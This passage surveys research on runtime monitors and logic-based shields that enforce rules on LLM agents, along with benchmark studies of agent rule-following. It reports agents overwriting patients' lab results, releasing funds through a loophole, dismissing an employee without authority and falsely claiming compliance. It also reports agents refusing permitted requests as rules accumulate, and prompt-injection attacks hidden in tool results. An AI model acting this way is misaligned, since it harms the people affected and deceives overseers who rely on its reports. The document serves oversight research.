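Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that if a monitor can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a bad one, every rule it can enforce is a safety property. This follows from three limits on the monitor. It observes a single run, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on comparing runs. If the steps so far break the rule, it has to stop the program even when one more step would fix the violation, because the program might end before taking that step. And it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

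One of Schneider's examples is a seller who takes payment for a service. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service. It can't make the seller deliver, because a seller who does nothing hasn't taken a forbidden step.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds for a reply" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the agent. If the rule instead allows at most five calls before a reply, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent after the fifth, although the customer then gets no reply. A monitor can observe the time, a customer's messages and a bank's decisions, but it cannot prevent them. It can enforce a rule about such events only if it can always avoid a violation by blocking one of the agent's actions.

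A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study such monitors in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. They require a monitor to be sound, so that the program's observable behavior obeys the rule, and transparent, so that a run which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. To meet both requirements, the monitor reports to the program that its actions have succeeded, but holds them back and carries them out only once the whole sequence is legal, much as a database does with a transaction.

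Suppose the rule is again G (accept → F refund). When the agent accepts a return, the monitor reports success but holds the acceptance back. If the agent later requests the refund, the monitor carries out both; otherwise the acceptance never takes effect. Every session obeys the rule, but some customers get neither an acceptance nor a refund.

For programs that may run forever, Ligatti and colleagues show that this technique works for what they call renewal properties, where an infinite run is legal exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are. "The program eventually closes every file it opens" isn't a renewal property if there are several files. A program can open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2 and so on. It eventually closes every file, but once it has started, some file is always open, so the monitor can never release what it is holding.

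Agent sessions are finite, which removes this difficulty. In theory, a monitor of this kind can then enforce any rule that a program can check on a finite trace, provided that a session with no actions satisfies the rule. A bare F refund fails this condition because a session with no actions contains no refund. The monitor cannot correct such a session, since in this model it acts only in response to the agent.

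The result is much weaker in practice because the monitor often can't simulate an action while holding it back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Similarly, an agent that asks a supplier for a quote needs the real quote before it can continue. Delaying an action can also change its effect, as with an order to buy shares, and the monitor may lack the password needed to insert an action of its own. With a language model, simulating an action also puts a false statement into the agent's context, and the agent may well repeat it to the customer. Delay therefore suits file edits and database writes, where the agent needs little more than a confirmation and the monitor can keep the changes in a staging area.

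A monitor for a language model agent usually refuses a call and returns an error message, so that the agent can try something else. Schneider found that adding this option to termination doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules, though it is more useful than ending the session. Xiao and colleagues' monitor can also redirect a call to a safer alternative or pass the decision to a person. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces a robot's whole plan if an automaton built from the safety rules rejects it. Temporal logic can be used to show that a replacement obeys the rules, but not that it is what the user wanted.

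### Shields built from logic

A monitor that only blocks violations uses the rules but no model of how the environment behaves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from both safety rules in LTL and an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states.

Their running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, while up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and after opening or closing the valve, the controller must wait at least three seconds before changing it again.

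At 95 litres, opening the valve breaks no rule, so a monitor that checks only for violations allows it. But if water enters at the full rate and none flows out, the level rises to 97, then 99, then 101. At 99 litres, the controller can avoid an overflow only by closing the valve too early, so the monitor has no legal action left to allow. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at the full rate raise the level from 93 litres to 99.

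To build the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues turn the rules and the abstraction into automata and combine them into one graph, which has 602 states for the tank. They treat the graph as a game in which the environment moves and the controller responds. An algorithm then works backwards from failure, as in reachability analysis, and removes every state from which the environment could force a violation. The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states.

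Each remaining state has at least one such action whatever the environment does, so the shield always has an action it can allow. It also interferes as little as possible. The paper proves that whenever the shield forbids an action, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, allowing it would risk a violation that no later choice could rule out.

The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check the choice afterwards and substitute another action if necessary. Both methods have counterparts for language models. If the shield designed by Anand and colleagues can access the model's next-token probabilities, it can prevent the model from writing a forbidden call. Without that access, it returns the result of its check as text after the model has proposed the call.

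Their shield also uses a game, in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the result. It marks the calls that would break a rule now or make a violation unavoidable later. Unlike an ordinary shield, it also marks the calls that bring the agent closer to completing its duties. Anand and colleagues added this because agents that only got refusals could keep repeating blocked calls and never finish. For example, when their shield blocks a booking because the agent hasn't checked the distance, it sends the agent an instruction to check it.

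Like any guarantee based on a model, this one fails if the model is wrong, for example if water comes in at 3 litres a second. For a software agent, a designer can be more cautious and use a model in which any tool may return any result, which is unlikely to leave anything out. But that model also allows every booking to be rejected, so the shield can't guarantee that the agent will eventually book the trip.

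### Rules that conflict

Prohibitions alone never conflict if the agent is free to stop, because doing nothing breaks none of them. Conflicts appear when a rule requires an action or when the world keeps changing while the agent waits, as with the tank.

Suppose one rule requires the call after a fraud alert to freeze the account, and another requires it to notify the customer. An agent that makes one call at a time can't obey both. Xiao and colleagues look for conflicts by testing whether any trace satisfies all the rules together. If none does, they report the smallest sets of conflicting rules. This test would miss the conflict between the two fraud rules, because a session without a fraud alert satisfies both. The designer would have to add the assumption that an alert occurs. The game used to build a shield exposes the conflict without that assumption, if the environment is allowed to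 raise an alert.

Other rules are compatible until the agent does things in the wrong order. Take the rule that every accepted return leads to a refund, and add one that forbids refunds after the agent closes the account:

G (accept → F refund)

G (close → G ¬refund)

An agent can obey both rules by issuing the refund first. If it tries to close the account while a refund is still due, the call breaks neither rule yet, so a monitor that checks the rules separately allows it. The second rule then blocks the refund, and the session can only end in a violation. An automaton built from both rules together would block the call to close the account.

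Xiao and colleagues check each rule separately, so the monitor can report which one failed. Schneider also recommends splitting a policy into simple parts, arguing that people struggle to understand a large one. Combining rules can also greatly increase the number of states, since ten automata with three states each can produce a joint automaton with 59,049. A reasonable compromise might be to combine only the rules that mention the same actions.

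If the rules forbid every available action, the monitor can't resolve the conflict by logic alone. Either someone has to decide in advance which rule gives way, or the agent has to ask a person, which every rule must then permit. A strict rule against sharing customer data, for example, could block the message explaining the problem to a human colleague.

### Facts the monitor cannot observe

An automaton needs the truth value of each proposition, and the tool calls often don't contain it. For one set of customer service policies, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a monitor can check from the names, arguments and order of the calls. They left out the rules that depend on facts in the company's database. A monitor could look up those facts, but it would need its own access to the database.

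A monitor can't enforce a rule in time if the rule depends on facts that only the action's result reveals. For example, if only the contents of a file show that it holds medical data, a monitor can't apply the rule "never open a file with medical data" until the agent has already opened it. The monitor can then withhold the contents from the agent, but it can't reverse anything else the tool did. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) builds this limit into its rule language, where a rule can refer only to the outputs of earlier steps.

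Rules about the flow of information are even harder to enforce. Whether a payroll file influenced an email depends on what the email would have said if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only what actually happened. Schneider shows that no monitor of the kind he studied can enforce such a rule exactly. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a file", but this also stops many harmless emails. The stricter rule works only if the definition of "send" includes every way the agent can get a message out, and Schneider warns that some of these may be hard to find.

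Finally, some propositions require judgement. The travel manual used by Anand and colleagues allows business class only for an urgent reason, and they found that agents often made one up. Their system uses a second language model to turn task descriptions and tool outputs into propositions, and *Sapien* sends questions of meaning to a language model classifier. If somebody has translated the English rule correctly, the automaton follows it exactly, but the monitor will still approve the ticket if the second model treats the invented reason as real.

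## Tests of agents whose rules are only stated in the prompt

A monitor takes work to build and can block useful actions, so developers need to know how often agents break rules without one. Researchers have measured this by giving agents a written rule that they are free to break. Violation rates range from zero to about 90%, depending on the model, where the rule appears and how strongly the task conflicts with it.

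### A safety rule in a grid world

Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, used a four-by-four grid in which the agent has to reach a green square. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, contains one of three safety rules that override every other task. The first forbids stepping on red floor, the second forbids picking up a blue key, and the third requires the agent to pick up a yellow ball before opening any door. Each rule has four scenarios, and the agent can reach the goal without breaking the rule in only two of them. Potham ran six models ten times in each scenario, both with and without the rule, for a total of 1,440 episodes.

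With the rule in the prompt, o4 mini followed it in every episode and Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking in 97%. Both models reason at length before they act. The other four followed it in 67% to 75% of episodes on average, but their results varied widely between rules. Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the red floor rule every time and never broke the other two. Every model always followed the ball rule, which Potham suggests may be because it states something to do instead of something to avoid. But the ball rule also differs in content, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

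The rules reduced task completion even where the agent could obey them and still finish. In one scenario, the agent must avoid red squares that block the direct path, but a safe detour exists. Agents reached the goal in 80% of episodes without the rule and 14% with it. Part of this drop occurs because an agent without the rule can walk straight across the red squares. A control with walls in place of red squares would have shown how much harder the detour is on its own. Still, many agents looped without making progress, which suggests that keeping a rule and planning around it are separate skills.

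In 95% of episodes, Llama 4 Scout did not pick up the blue key, compared with 30% for Llama 4 Maverick. According to Potham, Scout did better because it usually failed to carry out the pickup action at all. Its score therefore overstates how well it follows the rule.

### Tests in simulated workplaces

Later benchmarks use tasks closer to office work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial, and the user wants at least 50 invitations a day to save the trial from cancellation. Only 30 of the 55 patients qualify. MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' lab results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them with qualifying values.

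Each scenario has one prompt that requires the outcome and another that only describes it as desirable. Four language models scored the runs, and a run counted as a violation if the median score was in the range for intentional misconduct. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 had them in 21.2% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Changing the prompt often made no difference to whether a violation occurred. Across all models, 109 pairs of runs had violations under both prompts, 50 only when the outcome was required and 30 only when it was described as desirable.

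Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The system prompt included instructions to watch costs and mentioned an environmental regulation on large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated that the regulation requires certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The overall compliance rates, from 43.5% to 89.5%, are harder to interpret because they include prompts that only mention that a regulation exists and others that describe it as "not mandatory". An agent that picks the uncertified supplier when the regulation is "not mandatory" hasn't broken a rule.

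*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 65 tasks in fictional companies, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Programs check the final state of the files, mailboxes and calendars against 824 criteria, 28% of which concern forbidden actions. The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 23.5%. A failed trial does not necessarily involve a violation, since an agent can also fail by leaving a column out of a spreadsheet. Allowing one failed criterion per trial raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%.

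*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 office tasks that can't be finished without breaking a rule. The agent can't reach anyone who could grant an exception, so it can comply only by stopping and reporting. In one version, the user states the rule in the request. In another, the rule is in an internal document, and the agent has to learn from its tools that the rule applies. Twelve open models broke the rule in an average of 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and 32.2% when it was in a document.

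Lee and colleagues then told the agents to keep going until the task was done, and sent up to six automatic reminders to any agent that stopped. This raised the averages to 8.5% and 43.6%. In one task, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had one. Gemma 4 12B stopped twice, then released the money through a procedure meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user had stated the rule, the same model still had not released the money after all six reminders.

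Lee and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to the user's instruction than to rules they find in their surroundings. Part of the gap may arise simply because the user also names the items that the rule covers, whereas an agent reading the document has to work them out. Either way, the higher figure is the relevant one for a company whose rules are in documents.

| Study | Scenarios | Models | What the figure counts | Range across models |
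|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potham | 12 | 6 | Episodes in which the agent kept the rule | 67–100% |
| Li and colleagues | 40, with two prompts each | 12 | Runs with an intentional violation | 0–62.8% |
| Okamoto and colleagues | One purchase, with varied rules and penalties | 12 | Recommendations of a certified supplier | 43.5–89.5% |
| Panavas and colleagues | 65 | 20, in 30 configurations | Trials that met every criterion | 0.8–36.2% |
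| Lee and colleagues | 97 | 12 | Violations of a rule in a document, with reminders | 1.0–89.7% |

### Misapplied and forgotten rules

Some violations happen because the agent gets a fact wrong. In one handbook task, a manager must approve any unresolved accounting item over $5,000, but the analyst who incurred a $7,500 expense had posted the approval for it. Claude Opus 4.8 found the message and looked up its sender, but it confused two user IDs in its reasoning and concluded that the finance controller had approved the item. In another task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a lab report that was one day too old. The model never opened the report, although the date was in the file name.

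Agents given many rules in the prompt can also start refusing permitted requests. *SOPBench* (2025) covers customer service procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare, and labels each request as permitted or forbidden. Xiao and colleagues used it to compare ways of making agents follow the procedures. Prompting raised the safety score from 32% to 94%. But as the number of rules per task grew from 1 to 17, the prompted agent's success on permitted requests fell from 87% to 18% because it refused more of them. An enforcement layer therefore also needs to be compared with prompting on how many permitted requests the agent completes.

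It is harder to show that agents forget rules during a long task. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) extended travel-planning tasks to more than fifty steps and found that agents satisfied fewer of the constraints, even without time pressure. Forgetting could explain this, but a longer task also gives agents more chances to make mistakes. Panavas and colleagues believe, from reading failed runs, that a handbook's influence fades with each turn and tool call, but they did not vary the distance between the rule and the action.

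Forgetting explains little of the rule-breaking that Lee and colleagues observed. In 98.3% of cases where an agent given reminders violated a document's rule, the rule had appeared in its context before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such runs that a language model assessed, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting.

An agent can know a rule and still break it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, with and without tools. When the model could only write text, it never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. Asking an agent about its rules is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

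### Rules traded against the goal

The best evidence that agents weigh rules against their goals comes from experiments that hold the rule fixed and change only the incentive. Lee and colleagues, for example, used reminders to continue the task. About half of the added violations occurred before any reminder arrived, when the agent had only the initial instruction to finish. Few agents mistook a reminder for the user's permission, and a message with no instruction to continue had almost no effect.

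In tests by Okamoto and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt said that the regulation required certified suppliers. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100%. The smaller fine was no larger than the saving from using an uncertified supplier, so the agent seems to have treated it as a price. Deadlines had a stronger effect. When the prompt only reported the regulation and the smaller fine, an urgent request reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

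Breaking rules can also help an agent achieve its goals. In Jiang and Tang's tests, GPT-4o's average adherence fell from 0.711 to 0.545 under pressure, while its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690. They counted a goal as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to reach it, so a developer who tracks only completed work would see an improvement on tasks like these.

Agents often describe this trade-off openly. Okamoto and colleagues found that 96% of 6,743 non-compliant answers mentioned the regulation. When Li and colleagues later had models judge their own violations, the models rated between 61% and 96% of them unethical. In one handbook task, a vice president without the necessary authority ordered an employee's dismissal. GPT-5.5 searched for written authorisation from the two people who could give it, found none and dismissed the employee anyway. These statements are weaker evidence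 than the changes in incentives, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its action.

Agents' final reports are less accurate about violations. In the judged runs from Lee and colleagues' study, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations. Panavas and colleagues found confident claims of compliance at the end of nearly every failed run. To count violations, a developer has to check the tool logs.

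### Whether more capable models comply more

More capable models seem to make fewer mistakes in applying rules. No model passed more than 21.9% of the handbook trials in June 2026, but by July Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 36.2%. Extra reasoning improves scores less reliably. Raising the effort setting increased Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points.

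This trend does not appear for rules that conflict with the goal. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases, from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

Jiang and Tang argue that better reasoning speeds up the decline in adherence under pressure, because it helps a model make excuses. Their figures give this limited support. GPT-4o's adherence fell more under pressure than that of the small Qwen3-8B, but GPT-4o followed more of its constraints under high pressure than Qwen3-8B did under low pressure. Asking GPT-4o to first criticise its own plan increased the drop by only 0.014.

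A model's results on one benchmark are also a poor guide to its results on another. With a direct command in the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose a certified supplier at least 90% of the time at every level of fine. But it broke 89.7% of the document rules with reminders, the worst result of the twelve. GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of them, so low violation rates are possible without enforcement, at least on that test. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8.8% of scenarios.

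Compliance also depends on the type of rule. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports results for eight models in simulated economic tasks. GLM-5 broke explicit rules, such as numeric limits, in 2.7% of cases but violated privacy in 41.7%, and every model violated privacy in at least 17.7% of cases. Enforcement may therefore add less than hoped, since numeric limits are the easiest rules for a monitor to check and some models already follow them fairly well.

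### The limits of simulated conflicts

Researchers design these scenarios so that the rule and the goal conflict, which may seldom happen in ordinary work, so the figures don't estimate how often a deployed agent breaks rules. If one task in a hundred contained such a conflict, a violation rate of 43.6% would amount to about one violation in 230 tasks. A deployed agent could also often ask someone for approval, an option Lee and colleagues deliberately excluded.

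Small differences in setting can also change the results greatly. In two scenarios from Li and colleagues, an agent checks experimental data against a statistical threshold and writes a report. Models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal and 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. An average over 40 scenarios therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose.

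Jiang and Tang regard simulated results as a lower bound on rule-breaking, because real deployments add pressures such as legal liability. Simulations could instead overstate rule-breaking if a model recognises a test and breaks rules more freely because no real money or patient is involved. Okamoto and colleagues placed their agent in an ordinary workplace chat to make it less likely to recognise the test, but a realistic setting can't rule this out.

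Baselines vary so much that a study of enforcement has to measure its own instead of taking one from another benchmark. This means running the same model on the same tasks with enforcement switched off, as *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* does with three Qwen3 models.

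## Controlled tests of rule enforcement in software agents

Several teams have built monitors that check an agent's tool calls against formal rules, and have tested the same agents with and without them. The monitors greatly reduced violations, often to zero. But some teams wrote their rules for the risks they tested, and others probably counted violations using the same rules the monitor enforced, so a result of zero can overstate how well a monitor works. The effect on task completion is harder to predetermine through the design of the test, and it varies widely between methods.

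### A rule for transferring money

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes AgentSpec, a small language for writing agent rules, using the example of a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, but the agent might also encounter a new employee called Bob. The rule's trigger is a proposed transfer, its check is that the recipient isn't a family member, and its enforcement is to ask the user for approval.

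The monitor evaluates the check only when the trigger occurs. A check consists of one or more predicates, which are Python functions that receive the user's request and the trajectory so far and return true or false. If they all return true, the monitor enforces the rule, in this example by pausing the agent until the user approves or cancels the transfer. A rule can also end the task, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

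The rule depends on the function that decides who counts as family. If the function compares only first names, the agent can pay the wrong Bob without asking.

### Hand-written rules tested on known risks

Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 risky programming requests, with 30 in each of 25 categories. They wrote one rule per category. The agent refused some requests by itself, including all 30 that asked it to delete sensitive files. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%.

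The paper's headline figure of over 90% holds only without two categories in which the rules flagged nothing. Excluding them is reasonable because inspection showed that the 58 programs the agent wrote in those categories didn't contain the requested bug. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs.

The researchers acted as the user who inspected flagged programs. They judged about one in six of these programs harmless and let them run, including all 24 flagged for unsafe handling of stored data. Every request in the benchmark is risky, so the test can't measure how often these rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

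The second test does measure how rules affect safe tasks. In SafeAgentBench, an agent directs a simulated robot through household tasks, and the risky tasks have safe counterparts, such as pouring water onto a houseplant instead of a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out between 0% and 78.57% of the risky tasks in each of ten hazard categories. With 12 rules, it carried out none, but its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%. One rule, which lets the agent pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, covered 96 of the 250 risky tasks.

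The third test used eight driving scenarios in which a car had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or got stuck. Every run passed with the rules switched on. However, the rules came from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing such scenarios, and the car ran Apollo, a conventional driving system. The test shows that AgentSpec can enforce existing rules, but it isn't evidence about language model agents.

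For the code and household tests, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks. They say they guarded against overfitting by developing rules on a tenth of the data and testing on the rest, yet the code results cover all 30 requests in a category. Holding some back would have made little difference, since someone who writes a rule from a category's description already knows what kind of request to expect. These results are good evidence that a person who understands a danger can write a rule that stops it, but they don't measure how many dangers a developer would fail to anticipate.

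### Agent-C: checking a call against the whole session

The rules in the AgentSpec examples mostly apply to one action at a time. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. It keeps a trace of each call's arguments and result, along with relevant facts from the company's database at that moment, such as the owner of an order. The tools' developers supply read-only functions that fetch these facts. Agent-C can therefore enforce rules that depend on them, which a monitor limited to call names, arguments and order could not. However, it relies on no other process changing the database between the check and the call.

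A "before" rule names two calls and the conditions that connect them. For order details, the rule is roughly:

if the agent opens order *o* at step t, then at some step t′ < t it identified a customer, and that customer owns *o*

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula. The Z3 solver then checks whether the formula can be true. The formula leaves later steps open, so Z3 in effect searches for a continuation of the session that obeys all the rules. If none exists, Agent-C rejects the call. For example, if a rule requires another step before opening an order, an agent that opens an order as its first action fails the check, because no continuation can add an earlier step.

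Because the solver considers the rules together, it would also catch conflicts between them, such as closing an account before issuing a refund that is due. However, the check is optimistic because the continuation may include any tool results, so a call can pass even if the agent will later need a lucky result to obey the rules. A shield computed as a game against the environment, like the one by Anand and colleagues, is stricter.

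Agent-C handles a rejected call differently depending on the model. With open-weight models, it can see the probability of every possible next token and control how the call is written. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments, whose types Agent-C checks one by one. The solver then checks the complete call. If the call fails, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model try again. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. After a fixed number of failures, it adds an error message to the context and the session continues.

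In one retail session, Qwen3-8B first tried to open an order. Agent-C rejected the call, and the model then identified the customer by name and zip code and completed the exchange. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error message may do more than resampling to correct rejected calls. The researchers ran Claude at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, so resending an unchanged prompt would tend to produce the same call.

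The paper proves that if the trace satisfies the rules so far, it will still satisfy them after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof applies to the formal rules and the recorded trace, but does not show whether either is accurate.

### What 100% conformance means

Agent-C's developers tested it on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, in which a language model plays the customer. They added 34 adversarial tasks where the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Without Agent-C, both models conformed about 86% of the time on the 165 ordinary tasks.

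Three open-weight Qwen3 models averaged 37.79% conformance without a monitor, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. DynaGuard, a language model that reads the English policy and judges each call, reached 73.8%.

Agent-C scored 100% for conformance in all 20 combinations of model and task set. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* says it measured conformance by analysing the finished trace, but not whether the analysis used the English policy, the formal rules given to Agent-C or a separate set. The formal rules seem most likely, because they can differ from the English policy, and an independent check might have found violations where they do.

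For example, the policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal rule accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", even if the card doesn't exist. The policy also requires the customer's explicit confirmation before some changes. To make this checkable, the researchers added a tool for recording the confirmation, and the rule requires the agent to call it. An agent can break the policy and still satisfy the rule by calling the tool without asking the customer.

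If the researchers scored the traces with the enforced rules, the 100% result follows from the proof and shows only that the program works as designed. AgentSpec's 82.27% would also partly measure how closely its rules matched Agent-C's. Other teams deliberately use one set of rules for both enforcement and scoring. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) propose a single specification that can score a finished trace or check calls as the agent makes them. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, their monitor reaches the same verdict during a session as afterwards, provided its assumptions about the environment hold. This consistency is useful to developers, but it makes a monitored agent's conformance uninformative.

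The researchers listed by hand the calls that would count as harmful in each adversarial task, but the paper counts a run as harmful only if it also breaks the policy. Perfect conformance therefore guarantees zero harm. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 5 of the 17 retail tasks. In one, it tried to send a refund to a PayPal account although the customer had paid by credit card and the prompt forbade this. With Agent-C, no model caused any harm.

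Conformance scores also depend heavily on which rules are in the set. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded sessions from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, for rule violations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it had completed no task four times without a violation. Nearly every successful session broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule left out of the scoring, the model completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains four times without a violation.

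### Whether Agent-C helps agents finish tasks

τ-bench has its own test of whether the agent completed the task, so utility tells us more than conformance. The preprint's abstract says that Agent-C raised utility from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* for the ICLR 2026 conference gives lower figures, from 66.1% to 69.3% and from 61.0% to 64.3%. The second set matches the detailed results in the preprint, weighted by the number of tasks, and is probably correct.

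Either way, the gain of three percentage points is small, about five tasks out of 165. The reported error ranges reflect only variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. It is safer to conclude that Agent-C didn't reduce the utility of these two models than that it increased it.

The gains for weaker models are much larger. Qwen3-32B's utility on retail tasks rose from 25.52% to 53.31% with Agent-C, compared with 37.39% with AgentSpec. Part of this gain comes from the definition of utility, which counts a finished task only if the agent also obeyed the policy. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of retail tasks and had a utility of 76.52%, so it may have finished anywhere from 76.52% to 83.48% of them. With Agent-C it finished 80.46%. The paper doesn't report how many tasks agents finished regardless of whether they obeyed the policy, so Claude may have finished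 fewer tasks with the monitor even though its utility rose.

For a company that can't accept violations, the right measure is task completion within the rules. Most of the improvement on that measure seems to come from rejecting the call and telling the model why. Qwen3-8B's utility on retail tasks rose from 11.30% without a monitor to 36.52% when Agent-C could only discard whole calls and prompt again. Control over individual tokens raised it to 42.11% and cut the tokens discarded per model call from 257 to 18.

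### Contracts with the environment

ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, organises its temporal rules into contracts, an idea from the engineering of physical systems. A contract consists of an assumption A about the agent's environment and a guarantee G about the agent, and a session satisfies it if

A → G

For example, the assumption could be that a policy service provides valid authorisation data, and the guarantee could be that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If the service sends invalid data, the monitor reports an environment failure, regardless of how much the agent then refunds. The monitor intervenes when either the assumption or the guarantee has permanently failed, so the distinction mainly helps whoever has to fix the problem.

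The team's main live test was the SOPBench comparison, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks in each domain. Prompting raised safety, the share of forbidden requests handled correctly, from 32% to 94%, but cut the completion of permitted requests from 91% to 64%. ContrAgent raised safety to 98% and left completion almost unchanged at 90%. Using a second language model to judge each call matched ContrAgent's safety, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted requests.

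ContrAgent adds nothing to the agent's initial prompt, so the agent mostly learns of rules by breaking them and then receiving a message with the step it must take first. This works well for long procedures. With ten or more rules, the agent under ContrAgent completed all permitted requests, while the prompted agent refused many. With one or two rules, both methods were 100% safe, but the prompted agent completed 87% of permitted requests and the agent under ContrAgent 78%. Xiao and colleagues didn't report results for combining the two methods, which many developers would do.

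The case for enforcing rules outside the model is clearest when the agent is weaker. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the stronger model, the safety rate with prompting fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's completion rate fell from 90% to 68%, since a monitor can't supply skills that the agent lacks. In the healthcare domain, even the stronger model sometimes gave up after a refusal that invited it to retry.

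The 98% does not show what share of all violations ContrAgent would catch, because Xiao and colleagues compiled the rules from the procedures on which the benchmark's tasks are based. When they replayed 5,435 recorded sessions in which various models had acted unsafely, the rules caught about 75%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe sessions. The paper attributes the misses to gaps in the rule library rather than misread tool calls, because giving the monitor perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised the catch rate by only 0.3 points. The rules raised false alarms in under 1% of safe sessions for 19 of the 23 models, and in at most 4.5% for the other four.

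### Instructions hidden in tool results

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent against these attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that records whether the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The monitor blocks a call with outside effects if the call's target, such as a recipient, came from a tool result, was never mentioned by the user, and isn't one the task legitimately needs.

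The researchers replayed recorded sessions and counted an attack as stopped if the monitor would have blocked a call. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the completion rate for tasks without an attack fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. In the full test of 22 models, most of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent or changed what it wrote to the user.

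| Defence for GPT-4o | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% |
| Repeating the user's request in the prompt | 27.8% | 85.5% |
| ContrAgent | 11.1% | 71.8% |
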